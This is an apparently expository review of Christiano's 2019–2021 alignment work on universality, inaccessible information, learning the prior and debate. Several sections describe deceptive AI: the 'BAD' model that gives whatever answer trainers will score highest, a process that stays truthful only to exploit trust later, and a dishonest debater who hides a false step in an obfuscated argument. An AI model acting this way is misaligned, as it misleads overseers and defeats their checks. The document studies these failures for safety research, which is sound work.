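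Christiano thought this pattern of searching for a program and then using it might be so central that the definition should cover only that. He kept the definition general partly because the search can be hidden inside a larger computation. For example, the ideas that spread best in a very large group of people can together form systems with their own beliefs. He also saw no easy way to simplify the definition by restricting it.

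### Deduction

The easiest case is a program, f, that reasons in steps a person could repeat. Given a question and some context, f makes a short series of deductions from the facts in the context and a few axioms, then outputs an answer consistent with its deductions. Christiano's examples of axioms were the rules of poker and "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". The natural ascription procedure is to say that C believes whatever f deduces.

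HCH can match this in three steps.

1. It follows f's deductions on the historical questions and calculates how probable the known answers would be if the axioms were true.
2. It applies Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to how much better it predicted the data than its rivals did.
3. Having concluded that the axioms are probably true, it applies them to the new question just as f does.

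For example, suppose that Bob plays poker and the data cover 50 of his bluffs and 50 of his honest bets. His eyes twitched in 30 of the bluffs and 10 of the honest bets. One hypothesis is that they twitch in 60 percent of bluffs and 20 percent of honest bets. Another is that they twitch in 40 percent of bets, whether or not he is bluffing. The data are about 5,600 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. If HCH began with odds of 100 to 1 against the first hypothesis, it ends with odds of 56 to 1 in favor. If Bob's eyes then twitch on a new hand where a bluff and an honest bet were equally likely, HCH can conclude that the probability that he is bluffing is about 0.75.

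Even here, Christiano claimed only that HCH "may be able" to reach views as accurate as C's. The historical data support an axiom only to the extent that it affected the predictions. If f also has an axiom about how Bob plays for very high stakes, and no past hand had high stakes, the data provide little evidence for that axiom. HCH must also understand the axioms, and Christiano noted that they might involve alien concepts that HCH would first have to translate.

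### Modeling, and the bridge from atoms to people

Suppose f answers questions by simulating a physical situation. It sets up the starting conditions, uses a model M of how things move to predict a later state, and reads the answer off that state. HCH can calculate how well M accounts for the historical answers, conclude that M is accurate, and run M itself.

This gives HCH the final state, but HCH may not understand it. In Christiano's extreme example, f simulates, atom by atom, a room with Alice and Bob in it, which leaves HCH with a list of more than 10²⁸ atomic positions. Christiano assumed that some reasonable ascription procedure would credit C with extensive beliefs about Alice and Bob, though he conceded that "reasonable" is vague here. On that assumption, HCH has to work out facts about Alice and Bob from the atomic positions.

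He proposed that it search for a *bridging hypothesis*, a proposed translation between the quantities inside a computation and facts in human terms. One such hypothesis might be that Alice is the cluster of atoms that starts out in the chair by the window. HCH can test it in two ways:

- **Further facts.** If people who were there remember that Alice left at three o'clock, and the cluster moves out through the door at three, the hypothesis has explained something that the physics alone did not.
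- **Known constraints.** A person is in one place at a time and doesn't pass through walls. A hypothesis that identifies Alice with a certain volume of air fails as soon as a draft spreads that air around the room.

Finding a bridge could take a lot of computation. In a brute-force search through programs in order of length, each additional binary digit doubles the work, so finding a bridge 20 digits longer than f takes about a million times as many attempts as finding f. A perfect optimizer would find it without this extra work, but in one of Christiano's idealized schemes the optimizer can choose only among pieces of advice about as long as the description of C, and a much longer bridge would not fit.

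Christiano hoped that the bridge between atoms and people would not be much harder to find than the physics. The search selected f because it explained many facts about people, so f must already encode part of that correspondence. This is a good argument for the kinds of facts the historical questions covered. If those questions were about when Alice would leave the room, f needs a way to locate Alice. But it doesn't need a way to tell whether Alice believes what Bob is saying, even if the atoms settle that too. Shah had this kind of case in mind when he doubted, in his Alignment Newsletter, that an overseer could always put a computation's beliefs into plain English.

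Christiano allowed for an overseer that lacks the words to answer some question. Its belief can still be inferred from its answers to other questions that depend on that belief. This makes the requirement a little easier to meet, since HCH does not have to name everything in the simulation, though it still has to get the consequences right.

### Alien reasoning

People already understand deduction and simulation. Christiano expected that many other methods of reasoning work well in practice and would seem much stranger, and he worked through one invented example in detail. In it, f answers one kind of question, such as how likely the stock market is to rise today, by filling in a square matrix of numbers, A, and outputting the number in one corner.

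Each row of the matrix corresponds to a proposition, and so does each column. The proposition in row i is X(i), which is 1 if true and 0 if false, and X(0) is the one to forecast. Nothing in f states this correspondence, but the numbers behave as if A(i, j) were the expected value of X(i)·X(j), which is the probability that both propositions are true. Real probabilities would have to obey certain rules, and f imposes them on the matrix:

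- If the context implies that X(i) is true, then A(i, j) = A(j, j). The probability that both are true is just the probability of the other one.
- If X(i) and X(j) together imply X(k), then A(i, j) ≤ A(i, k).
- No weighted sum of the propositions can have a square whose expected value is negative. A matrix that meets this condition is *positive semidefinite*.

Many matrices satisfy all these rules, and f picks the one with the largest log determinant. The determinant is a single number computed from all the entries of a matrix. Since the logarithm rises whenever the determinant does, the matrix f picks also has the largest determinant.

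A small example shows how this can produce sensible beliefs. Let T be a proposition that is certainly true, and let R and S be propositions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. The only unknown is a, the probability that R and S are both true.

| | T | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **R** | 0.6 | 0.6 | a |
| **S** | 0.5 | a | 0.5 |

The determinant of this matrix is

0.06 − (a − 0.3)²,

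which is largest when a = 0.3. That is 0.6 × 0.5, the probability that R and S are both true if they have nothing to do with each other. So f treats the two propositions as independent, as a sensible person with no further information might, although it contains no rule about independence.

The method can also make a forecast. Suppose that R still has a probability of 0.6, that R would certainly make the market rise, and that x is the unknown probability of a rise. The rules force the entry for R and a rise together to be 0.6. With rows for T, R and the rise, the determinant is

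0.6 · (1 − x) · (x − 0.6),

which is largest at x = 0.8. A person could reach the same figure by reasoning that the market will certainly rise if R is true and has an even chance otherwise, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. But f didn't reason that way. It adjusted a grid of numbers until the determinant stopped growing.

The output is only the 0.8, but the rest of the matrix amounts to beliefs about every other proposition. If f has predicted well for years, people have some reason to believe those too, though they should not do so blindly. In the first example, the positive semidefinite condition alone would allow a = 0.06, which would give a probability of −0.04 that R and S are both false.

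### Why an explanation of the method won't do

Christiano could give a kind of argument for why the chosen matrix should tend to encode accurate beliefs, but he didn't think a universal overseer could count on finding such an argument and trusting the matrix because of it. Finding out why f works is a separate problem from finding f, and might be much harder. An explanation that people could follow might also be much longer than f itself, so even a debate between perfect debaters would have to run on a larger scale. He also didn't expect every good method of reasoning to have a clean argument for it. He chose the matrix because it is easy to imagine a human judge who doesn't know the argument, and this judge is in the same position as one facing a method for which no argument exists.

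In his later explanation of universality, Shimi was sympathetic to the demand that an overseer understand any heuristic that works, but thought it relied on a conjecture that every good heuristic has a simple enough explanation. He believed the conjecture, but Christiano was trying to do without it and so could rely only on f's record.

### Learning to trust the matrix

A Bayesian, meaning someone who updates by Bayes' rule, can easily learn from this record that f's forecasts are good. Learning what the other entries mean and whether to believe them is hard. HCH would have to search for a correspondence between rows and propositions, and the hope, as before, is that this is not much harder than finding f. Even with a list of twenty propositions, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match them with twenty rows, and a real overseer would have no such list.

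Christiano then argued that a sufficiently sophisticated Bayesian would probably come to trust the matrix under the right correspondence. His argument relies on giving more complicated hypotheses a lower probability before seeing any evidence.

1. Because f predicts so well, the Bayesian comes to believe that f's forecasts are good.
2. This is a complicated claim, since stating it means specifying f, including a long list of constraints on a matrix. The Bayesian therefore looks for a simpler account that implies it.
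3. The correspondence helps to provide one. Given that the rows stand for particular propositions, the constraints follow from facts about the world that the Bayesian already knows, and there is no need to list them one by one.
4. Two explanations of f's success are now available. In explanation (a), f takes the constraints that the correspondence implies, maximizes the log determinant, and gets a matrix that makes good predictions. In explanation (b), the world itself tends to fit matrices with a higher log determinant, when one reads them through the correspondence.
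5. Explanation (b) accounts at once for why f's constraints match known facts and for why its forecasts come true. Explanation (a) needs a separate claim for each. If (b) is simpler for this reason, the Bayesian will prefer it, and will then trust the whole matrix.

Almost everything depends on step 5. Both explanations fit every past forecast equally well, so historical data can't favor either one. Suppose each additional binary digit needed to state a hypothesis halves its initial probability. If (b) is ten digits shorter than (a), the Bayesian will always favor it by 1,024 to 1. If (a) is ten digits shorter, the Bayesian will keep trusting f's forecasts but never the rest of the matrix.

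Christiano hoped that simplicity would favor the correspondence exactly when people would, on reflection, believe that the matrix captures reality. Where they would be unsure, he hoped that the Bayesian would be unsure too. He had no proof of either. He called the discussion "pretty speculative" and said that it was hard to make careful, partly because he had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applied to this setting. He was more optimistic because the argument matched his intuitions about how a reasonable Bayesian ought to think, which is weak support for a step that every harder case relies on.

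### A process that designs another process

Programmers often trust code they have barely tested, because they understand why it should work and need tests only to catch mistakes. For example, someone who writes an automated mathematician that accepts only proofs approved by a proof checker doesn't need to watch it succeed a thousand times before trusting it. Similarly, an agent may begin with strategies that worked in training and later reason its way to new ones, which it adopts with little or no testing.

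In Christiano's version of this case, C contains a process f that designs a new reasoning process g. There may be no record from which HCH could learn that g works. People outside trust g because they trust f, and f trusts g. An overseer that is already universal in other respects dominates f, so if f is justified in thinking that g will work, the overseer believes this too and understands why. Dominating g is the original problem again, except that the overseer also starts with what f knows. If f has designed g to deceive people, the overseer should know that too.

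Christiano thought this would work unless the overseer's approach depended closely on what the observer initially knew. He did not work out how much effort it would take over many generations. If matching each new process took twice as much effort as the last, the effort would grow 1,024-fold over ten generations, but if it took only a tenth more each time, the effort would grow about 2.6-fold. He also had not combined this kind of inherited trust with the statistical reasoning of the earlier cases, which a complete argument for universality would require. He was still tentatively optimistic about agents that design new agents, and much more worried about opaque computations that "just work".

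### Zhu's question about Ramanujan

In February 2019, Alex Zhu tested the idea against a human example in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, mostly identities and equations, and later mathematicians have proved almost all of them correct. He credited his insights to his family goddess. Zhu reasoned that if HCH is universal, it should epistemically dominate an AI theorem-prover that thinks the way Ramanujan did.

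One of Zhu's examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on), which solved every puzzle of this kind at once. He said he knew immediately that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, it came to him.

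The answer is easy to check. The condition on the street simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2, and both sides equal 41,616 when n = 288 and x = 204. Zhu agreed that reasoning in explicit verbal steps is good enough for this kind of verification. But he saw no reason to expect it to reproduce the intuitions behind the results, especially since he knew of no later mathematician who had reasoned in Ramanujan's style. He thought universality required reproducing those intuitions, though he allowed that he might be wrong.

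A later reply argued that the legend exaggerates the mystery. With a little rearrangement, the street puzzle becomes

(2n + 1)² − 2 · (2x)² = 1,

which is a case of Pell's equation, and continued fractions are the standard way to solve Pell's equation. An experienced mathematician could see the connection within a minute. The reply also quoted an account of Bruce Berndt, who proved the 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan kept before he went to Cambridge, and who was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step. On this view Ramanujan was brilliant in the way other great mathematicians are, and a system that could imitate them could imitate him. This makes the historical example less worrying. It doesn't help with a theorem-prover that a search found and whose methods really are unlike anyone's.

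### Dai's inference: oversight as reverse engineering

Wei Dai, replying to Zhu, guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the theorem-prover, find out how and why it works, and then reason in the same way. This seemed possible to him, but he didn't see why it should be quick. Christiano had assumed that HCH needs only a small constant k times the budget of the computations it dominates, and untangling a convoluted algorithm could take far more. HCH might first need a good theory of logical uncertainty, that is, of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It would then have to recognize that the theorem-prover uses a rough version of that theory to guide its search.

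In filtered-HCH, HCH checks its own work. Dai suggested that the filter could stay within its budget by rejecting any computation that would take more than that to understand. He did not think Christiano was proposing this, and it resembles the cautious overseer that Christiano had rejected as uncompetitive.

Training usually changes a model a little at a time, always in the direction that improves its score. Dai argued that if the overseer supplies the scores and understands everything the model is doing, it is in effect programming the model by hand, moving it from a random starting point toward a design the overseer could have written down. Ordinary programming would probably produce that design much more efficiently. He saw three possible resolutions: amplification might have less to do with machine learning than it appears to, machine learning might come to use something other than small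 local improvements, or people might have to find a way to make amplification safe without an overseer that understands everything.

Nobody confirmed or rejected these guesses, so in March he raised them again, this time as a threat to competitiveness. He ranked three ways to build an AI. Programming by nudging should be worse than less restricted kinds of programming, such as having AIs design better AIs however they like. Those are presumably worse than machine learning without safety restrictions, since otherwise machine learning would not be the standard to match. If amplification is programming by nudging, it would be the least competitive of the three.

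### What Christiano's replies settle

Christiano answered that an overseer needs to understand what facts a model "knows", which is less than understanding everything the model does. His example was linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data. Given the floor areas and prices of ten thousand apartments, it might estimate that each additional square meter adds 3,000 dollars to the price. Someone who has the same data and knows the procedure will accept that figure, because it only summarizes the data. Christiano thought that linear regression probably doesn't know anything its user doesn't, even though running it is much easier than choosing the numbers by hand. Training can therefore save an overseer work without producing a model that knows more than the overseer does.

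He also gave an answer that applies to Ramanujan, which is that a universal reasoner may use an intuition "because it works". Suppose a theorem-prover has the intuition that a theorem is true, and people have checked many such intuitions against proofs. HCH can ask, as one of its subquestions, how often the process behind these intuitions has been right, and then rely on the new intuition without reproducing it. HCH has to do more only when the intuition reflects facts that nobody can test against the historical data that led people to trust it. Zhu's worry assumed that HCH would have to think like Ramanujan to share his confidence in a theorem, and on this account it doesn't.

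The theorem-prover may also make claims of a kind that nobody can check. Christiano thought HCH could often extend its trust to those as well, by comparing two hypotheses about a process P:

- P outputs true statements.
- P outputs true statements just in the cases that people can check.

Both hypotheses fit any record of successful checks, so choosing between them depends on which was more probable to begin with. Christiano expected the first to be more probable. Dai objected that the second could still have a probability of almost 50 percent, which would be unsafe, particularly in a scheme that has to rely on many such judgments. Christiano asked where the 50 percent came from. The two hypotheses would have to start out about equally probable, and the second is more complicated because it includes an exception. But Dai's point holds for much smaller probabilities. If HCH relied on a hundred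 such processes, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of being reliable only where people check, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one had this flaw.

Christiano's other response was that this would probably not be catastrophic. A process that is merely wrong about things nobody can check may do limited harm. The danger comes from a process that makes true statements only to earn trust it can exploit later, because HCH can't dominate such a process without knowing what it is planning.

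Dai asked whether this meant the overseer needs to understand a model only well enough to be sure it isn't doing anything malign, which might be much easier than reverse engineering. Christiano said no. The standard is what the model knows, and it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what counts as malign.

The replies refute the analogy with manual programming, because an overseer can accept what a training procedure finds without being able to design it. They are a much weaker answer to Dai's first doubt, that the overseer's budget might have to grow much faster than the model's. Linear regression is a very favorable example, since its inner workings are a short list of numbers with obvious meanings. The matrix and the room full of atoms are harder because somebody has to find out what the numbers mean, and Christiano only hoped that this would take few resources. Some reverse engineering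 also seems unavoidable against a process that is waiting to exploit its overseer, since its track record can't reveal this. When Dai pressed him, Christiano referred him back to the modeling and alien-reasoning examples. He said that there was a lot of fuzziness at this point, and that it might decide whether ascription universality is possible at all.

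## 2020: knowledge that cannot be checked and arguments that cannot be judged

In June 2020 Christiano wrote that amplification and debate were probably not enough on their own to keep very capable AI aligned. He expected trained models to eventually know things that no amount of amplification would produce, and he called such knowledge *inaccessible information*.

Suppose developers train a model to predict what Alice will say next. They can check each prediction against what she says. To predict well, the model may build a detailed picture of her thoughts, but the developers cannot check an answer to "What is Alice thinking?" They can access that picture only indirectly, for example by asking what Alice would say under different conditions.

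### What makes information accessible

Christiano's informal definition gives two ways for information to be accessible:

- **Checking.** People can test it themselves, using other accessible information. A single test at some point in training is enough.
- **Transfer.** The simplest model that provides some accessible information also provides this. For example, a model that learns to predict the next day by simulating the physics accurately may also predict the next month if it runs for longer.

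Information is accessible if people can reach it by some chain of these two steps, and inaccessible otherwise. Christiano listed pairs of questions that probably fall on opposite sides of the line, including these:

| Probably accessible | Probably inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What will Alice say? | What is Alice thinking? |
| What does my bank statement show? | How much money do I really have? |
| What do I see on my screen? | Has someone taken over my computer? |
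| Will the machine break tomorrow? | Does this part have damage that is hard to see? |
| Is this argument convincing? | Is this argument correct? |

He was unsure how to classify predictions about the distant future. Nobody can check them during training, so they are accessible only if short-term prediction transfers to long-term prediction.

One commenter objected that the simplest model that answers the checkable questions might answer the others falsely. Christiano replied that only correct transfer counts, so a model's answer that Neptune weighs 100 kilograms doesn't make Neptune's weight accessible. The commenter answered that people still couldn't tell correct from incorrect transfer, and so would have no reason to rely on either. This matters for an overseer because universality requires both that the overseer be right and that an observer trust what it says.

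*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem using an imagined world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. People there train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the positions many days ahead. Its forecasts are easy to check, but they don't explain why the planets move as they do.

Christiano was less worried about scientific theories than this example might suggest, because they are usually very simple. He was more concerned about knowledge that resembles intuition. Someone may sense that one tower of cards is more stable than another, or that some code will be hard to maintain, and have no better justification than a long record of being right. A large model could have a great many such intuitions.

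### How a model can learn to say what passes

Suppose a model M answers only checkable questions, such as what Alice will say. Developers would like a related model, M\*, that uses the same knowledge to explain what she is thinking. M\* needs extra machinery to turn its internal picture of Alice into words. This machinery is the bridging hypothesis of 2019, except that it now has to be part of the model.

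The developers might try to get M\* by rewarding correct answers wherever they can check them, and plausible, consistent answers everywhere else. M fails this test because it can't give plausible answers about Alice's thoughts. But a third model, which Christiano called BAD, can pass it. BAD works out which answer its trainers will score highest and gives that answer. If asked whether Alice is happy, M\* uses its model of her psychology, while BAD gives the answer that the questioner will find most believable.

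The developers compute the score themselves, so what will score well is accessible information, which M can already predict. BAD therefore only has to replace one question with another, whereas M\* has to translate its picture of Alice. Suppose that M\* takes 1,000 more bits to specify than M, that BAD takes 100 more, and that each bit halves a model's initial probability. If both score equally well in training, BAD ends up 2⁹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁷¹, times as probable as M\*. Real training doesn't weigh models by length in exactly this way, and nobody knows the true lengths, but the example shows how a preference for simple models could work against honesty.

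Equal scores are also the best the developers can hope for. If the truth sometimes looks slightly wrong to them, BAD scores higher than M\*. BAD does worse only when the model understands its trainers too poorly to predict what they will reward. Christiano thought models would no longer have this problem by about human level.

The argument undercuts Christiano's 2019 reply to Dai. He had argued that a process with a good record is more likely to be truthful everywhere than only where people can check, because the second possibility adds an exception. BAD follows one rule for every question, without exception, and that rule produces true statements wherever people can check because true statements score best there. Christiano did not compare the two arguments himself, but if training tends to produce BAD, a good record on checkable questions is much weaker evidence of truthfulness on the others.

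He saw several ways to attack the problem and was not confident in any of them:

- BAD first works out what is true and then decides what to say, which takes more computation than simply reporting the truth. A preference for cheap models would favor M\*, but giving up the preference for simple ones might make the whole method uncompetitive.
- Even a crude view of a model's inner workings might show whether it is reporting or strategizing. Christiano knew of no concrete way to do this, but also of no clear reason why it was impossible.
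- If weak models start out honest, each version of a model could help to check the next.
- Two models that can't communicate but have to tell the same story might find the truth the easiest story to agree on. He thought this particular scheme was unlikely to work.

He rejected the idea of keeping a model ignorant of how its trainers score it, because a capable model would probably find out.

### When missing knowledge becomes dangerous

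People could avoid needing inaccessible information by judging every plan on its measurable results. Christiano compared this to a company that makes every decision by running controlled tests on numbers it can easily check. Such a company would use up everything it couldn't measure. Its code would become unmaintainable, it would lose its customers' goodwill, and it would get into trouble with regulators. He expected people who relied on measurable substitutes to lose to AI systems that used everything they knew, just as this company would lose to better-run ones.

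Inaccessible facts are a danger as well as a handicap only if some AI system can use them to pursue a goal of its own. That goal has to be accessible, or training could not produce a system that pursues it. Christiano thought that "total reward over the next 50 years" might be accessible as an extension of "total reward over the next 50 minutes". People specifically need to know how well a plan serves them, whereas an unaligned system can pursue any accessible long-term goal. For example, it might be possible to verify that a plan produces a lot of paperclips, but not that an equally effective plan leaves people better off.

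### What this takes away from universality

Christiano still considered amplification the best concrete plan available. It deals with the ways an agent can be faster, larger, more experienced or more sophisticated than its overseer. He said he had not become more pessimistic and was looking for the hard cases, which he suspected would be hard for every other approach too.

In reply to a commenter who asked for examples of knowledge that amplification would never produce, he described someone asking which action will put them in the best position to flourish. The answer depends on which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is and whether anyone is manipulating that person. A model's view of these things may rest on internal features that only trial and error has validated, so people can't get at them by checking or by transfer. In November 2021, replying to the question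 *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, he still referred to inaccessible information when explaining why he expected limits on what models trained by amplification could do.

If he was right, we can no longer assume that a large enough tree of people, given the model and its training data, will arrive at everything the model has learned. Christiano did not say that this refuted ascription universality, but the refutation follows if a reasonable ascription procedure credits the model with beliefs about Alice's thoughts that amplification never produces. The amplified overseer then can't match those beliefs, and doesn't dominate the model. Denying that any reasonable procedure would credit the model with such beliefs would avoid this conclusion, but it would contradict what Christiano assumed in 2019 about the atom-by-atom simulation of Alice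 and Bob. A definition that left these beliefs out would also no longer cover much of what makes the model dangerous.

### Learning the prior

In July 2020 Christiano proposed a fix, which starts from the fact that training data alone doesn't determine what a network learns. Many rules fit any set of examples, and a learning algorithm has to favor some over others. Shah explained in the Alignment Newsletter that this preference can be thought of as the algorithm's prior, and that a neural network's prior is much worse than a person's.

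Christiano thought a bad prior was a safety problem as well as a waste of data. His example was a prior that gives shorter programs higher probability, where programs are written in a language that requires every character to be repeated ten times. If the true explanation of some data takes 1,000 characters in an ordinary language, it takes 10,000 in this one. But an interpreter for the ordinary language might take only 200 characters, or 2,000 with the repetition, and the explanation could then be written in its original 1,000. That program would total 3,000 characters, so this prior would give it a higher probability than the direct 10,000-character version.

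The system has then learned a better prior inside its own bad one. Christiano worried that the inner prior might belong to an agent with its own goals, like the malicious models of the world that had concerned him in 2019. He again proposed starting with a prior good enough that no inner agent could improve on it.

The procedure uses a set D of questions with known answers, such as forecasts from the past few years, and a set D\* of new questions, such as forecasts that matter for planning. A person could study a small D and then make the new forecasts, but D may contain billions of examples, and the person may have time for only a few pages of background reading. Learning the prior is a way to find out what those pages, called z, should contain.

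1. People judge how plausible various texts z are on their face. A model learns to predict their judgments, written Prior(z).
2. People look at a question x together with a text z, and say how likely an answer y would be if z were true. A second model, f(y | x, z), learns to predict what they say.
3. A search looks for the text z\* with the highest value of

   log Prior(z) + Σ log f(y | x, z),

   where the sum covers every question and answer in D. As the search reaches new texts, people judge some of those too, and f trains on their judgments.
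4. People read z\* and use it to answer a random sample of the questions in D\*.
5. A model learns to imitate these answers and then answers the rest of D\*.

The expression in step 3 is Bayes' rule written in logarithms. It favors a text that people find believable and that leads them to the right answers on known cases. Nobody has to think about more than one example at a time.

Beth Barnes, who later renamed the scheme *imitative generalization*, explained it with photographs of dogs. Every husky in D stands on snow, but some in D\* stand on grass, and the people labeling the photos don't know what a husky looks like. A network may learn that a photo with a white lower half shows a husky. People who read this rule would find it absurd and prefer a text that describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

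Suppose D has 1,000 photos of huskies, and either text leads people to give the right label a probability of 0.95 each time. The sums are then equal, so the prior decides. If people find the sensible text a thousand times more plausible, its total is higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9. But if the snow text instead led them to a probability of 0.96, it would gain 1,000 × log(0.96/0.95), or about 10.5, and the search would choose it. The human prior can therefore decide between rules that fit about equally well, but it can't always reject a shortcut that fits noticeably better.

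The scheme avoids BAD by never relying on a network to generalize from questions that people can check to questions that they can't. People answer the harder questions themselves with the help of z\*, and the network only imitates them on random samples of the questions it will later answer. This guarantees good answers only on average. A commenter imagined a model that trains on N human answers, then answers 10N questions, with a 1/(10N) probability of giving a catastrophic answer each time. Such a model has about a 90 percent chance of giving no catastrophic answer in training and a 63 percent chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that rare failures needed a separate solution. But without something like z\*, people couldn't tell good answers from bad ones even on average.

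Another reader asked how this differed from training a model to make predictions and explain them, with a penalty for explanations that sound fishy. Barnes answered that nothing would tie those explanations to the model's actual reasoning. In her scheme, people must predict using z, so a text that sounds good but doesn't help them predict gets a low total.

### Whether anyone could read z

The text z\* has to contain everything useful that a network trained on D could learn. Christiano considered a z with trillions of words, like a library of books about the world. No one would read it all, but a separate model could produce any passage on request. People would judge questions through amplification or a debate in which each side quotes the passages that support its case.

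But some knowledge may take too many words to write down. Barnes imagined a blind person sorting the dog photos with written instructions for calculating edges from individual pixels. She suggested that z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. If the notes identify the parts that respond to floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats, the person can use those parts without knowing how they work.

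But the notes have to be accurate. Calling the snow detector a husky detector wouldn't hurt the network's performance on D, so people would have to notice that the ears, tail and coat don't affect its classification. Barnes said it was unclear whether any notes would let a person understand a network well enough to use all of its knowledge. The search also rewards notes for seeming plausible, so people must be good at spotting notes that are plausible but wrong. The scheme therefore still requires much of the understanding that informed oversight did.

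The reader who had asked about fishy explanations also doubted that people could assign a sensible probability to a huge collection of interacting claims. Barnes replied that people have no better prior than their own best judgment, aided by amplification, and that they only need to say whether a change makes z more or less plausible. She was less sure how serious the difficulty would be in practice, and described imitative generalization as more a research proposal than an algorithm.

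Christiano was more hopeful in July than he had been in June. He wrote that he knew of nothing that might be a fundamental obstacle to amplification and debate, though both still needed a lot of work before they would be usable.

### An argument that is wrong somewhere

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described a new obstacle, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can offer a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find.

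Debate was supposed to cope with trees of claims too large for anyone to read, because the honest debater would steer the dispute toward the mistake. Earlier proofs had shown that this could work for exponentially large trees if the debaters have unlimited computing power, since they can then always find the mistake. A real debater, however, may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong.

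The dishonest debater can create this situation deliberately by choosing subclaims that are about as likely to be true as false. Barnes and Christiano gave a version in formal logic:

1. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has a 50 percent chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it can't imply F, and if A is false, the first claim fails.
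2. To defend A, the debater picks another such statement, B, and claims "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A is true". If A is true, both of these hold. If A is false, exactly one of them fails, and which one depends on B.
3. The debater defends "A implies F" in the same way with a new statement, and continues like this for each claim.

Each layer doubles the number of claims, but only one claim in each layer is false. After ten layers there are 1,024 claims. Each has a 99.9 percent chance of being true, and neither debater knows which one is false.

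Suppose the judge can inspect one step. The honest debater can only guess where to look, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the mistake. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, seeing one correct step lowers the judge's probability that it is flawed from 50 percent to about 49.98 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding the mistake, the judge would have to inspect 973 of the 1,024 steps. An argument with twenty layers has more than a million steps.

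The honest debater can point out that a long argument can be unreliable even when each step is very reliable. If 1,024 steps each had an independent 99.9 percent chance of being right, there would be only a 36 percent chance that all of them were right. But the dishonest debater can make the same objection to a long argument for the truth. If the judge rejects all such long arguments, they will reject sound ones too, but if they accept them all, they can be led to believe anything.

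Heavily penalizing the rare mistake that the judge finds, as in Saunders's plan for plagiarism, wouldn't help much, because training would almost never apply the penalty.

### Why honest arguments look the same

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the symmetry with RSA-2048, the large number from the worst-case example. The honest debater claims that it has prime factors smaller than itself, and offers a proof that a standard test for such numbers is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to say which. The dishonest debater likewise says that some step in the honest proof must be wrong, but that it is hard to say where.

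The researchers didn't expect this particular trick to work, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof about a test. But on the physics questions that people debated for them, the researchers could build flawed arguments that they themselves couldn't distinguish from honest ones.

Like an obfuscated argument, an honest one can be long and depend on many steps being right, and it can differ from the reasoning that led the debater to its answer. An expert who knows an answer from years of experience has to replace intuition with many small steps that a layperson can check. The expert may also see that the opponent's approach is messy and that mistakes in it will be hard to find, but be unable to prove this to the judge. Barnes agreed with a commenter that the obvious next step was to debate whether an argument is obfuscated, but she worried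 that debate is bad at handling this kind of judgment, which comes from seeing many similar problems.

Some long arguments are still safe to trust. Suppose a conclusion can be false only if at least a tenth of its supporting steps are wrong. If it is false, checking 44 random steps has about a 99 percent chance of finding a mistake, however many steps there are. An argument short enough to write out in full is also safe, since a model that imitates a human checker can read all of it. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions could not be justified in either of these ways.

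Amplification has the same weakness. Barnes explained that an obfuscated argument in amplification is a way of splitting a question that includes subquestions the model can't answer. A tree that splits a question badly and gets the wrong answer can look just like one that splits it well, unless someone unpacks the whole tree. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why unpacking it may be infeasible. A computation may be short in a form that an AI can judge but too long for the AI to write out in a form that people can judge. If the human version takes the cube of the number of steps, for example, a million steps become 10¹⁸. A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, tries to keep a dishonest debater from exploiting this gap.

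### What is left of the large tree

Here we cannot assume that people can trust a huge tree of reasoning after following a few well-chosen paths through it. Barnes and Christiano concluded this themselves, writing that debate might still verify arguments too large for an unaided person to check, but that those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

They cited ascription universality only as a more detailed account of what a model "knows", and did not say what their result meant for it. The result doesn't seem to affect the idealized regime of 2019, since a perfect optimizer would find the false step. But it is a problem for the practical regime, where an overseer was supposed to make up for imperfect optimization by sharing the model's weights or looking inside it. A debater can have full access to the model's knowledge and still not find the mistake,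 because the model doesn't know where it is either. The overseer then fails to establish that the conclusion is false, even though the model knows it is.

Barnes and Christiano thought researchers could either look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find mistakes, or find a way to trust what models learn from data without verifying each conclusion by debate. They mentioned learning the prior as an example of the second. But the ambitious version of learning the prior relied on debate or amplification to judge a z too large for anyone to read, so it still has the problem it was meant to avoid.

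Christiano later moved away from the idea of an enormous z, partly for reasons like these. He came to think that z would have to be about the size of the network it competes with and look a lot like that network's weights. A person would then have to read those weights well enough to work out what they imply about new cases. He said this seemed really hard and might in some sense just restate the original problem.

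## 2021: the problem restated as eliciting latent knowledge

If people can't read what a network has learned, developers could instead train the network to tell them. Christiano spent much of 2021 on the simplest way to do this. Developers train an AI on some task, such as making money, and also train it to answer questions about the world, using only questions that people can answer reliably. They hope it will then answer harder questions honestly too. If it buys a stock because it predicts a merger, it should mention the merger when someone asks. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reported that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expected some version of this to work once models were smart enough. Many alignment researchers doubted the whole project. Christiano wanted to find the simplest case in which the approach would fail.

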